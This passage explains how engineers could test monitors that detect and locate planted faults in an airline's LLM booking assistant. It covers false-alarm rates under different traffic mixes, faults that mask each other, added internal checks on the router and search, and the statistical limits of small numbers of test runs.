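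Suppose the 100 runs without a fault produce 12 alarms, nine of them on the 25 Portuguese days. The false-alarm rate is 12% overall but 36% on those days. A monitor that cannot detect a fault would still appear to detect it on 36% of Portuguese days, so the engineers should compare detections with false alarms under the same mix.

In the runs with two faults, the engineers count separately how often the monitors identify both places, only one, or neither. This set can never identify both because its output is a single place. One fault can also mask another. If a router fault sends every booking request to staff, the tool never runs, so a fault in the tool stays hidden until someone repairs the router. The engineers should therefore rerun the monitors after repairing each fault.

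### Deciding what to add

A more sensitive alarm for the whole system could help only with the ten faults that the monitors missed. The monitors detected another 60 faults but did not locate them correctly, and 50 of these were in the router, the search or the prompt assembly. Locating all 50 would raise the share of correctly located faults from 30% to 80%.

The engineers first check whether they can work out a fault's location from the existing readings, as was possible with the activations in the early version of OLMo. They can train a simple classifier on four of the five faults from each place and test it on the fifth. If it predicts the right place, they can keep the same readings and interpret them differently. The classifier is unlikely to work here, because the LLM is given only messages and replies. An outdated page and a missing paragraph can both lead to the same wrong fee, and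 the reply doesn't show which one caused it.

The airline therefore needs measurements from inside the system. Every hour, it could send a fixed set of questions through the router and check the labels, and send a fixed set of queries through the search and check the passages it returns. A third check could compare each passage that leaves the search with the text that reaches the model. A fault in the router, in the search or between the search and the model would then produce its own pattern of check results, as long as the router and search checks use separate inputs. Otherwise, a misrouted question would make the search look faulty too.

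Each check adds its own false alarms. Fixed questions miss faults in policy pages they do not cover. Comparing passages requires the airline to log full prompts, which may contain customers' personal details.

The engineers then repeat the test with new faults, because they chose the additional checks to suit the old ones. Twenty runs per place give only a rough estimate. If the first set's true rate of locating prompt-assembly faults were 14%, it would still locate none in 20 independent runs about 5% of the time. The runs are also not fully independent, because each fault appears under four mixes.

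Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Testers can make each new test more realistic by adding cases from real incidents, starting with a baggage policy in a format that the search cannot index.
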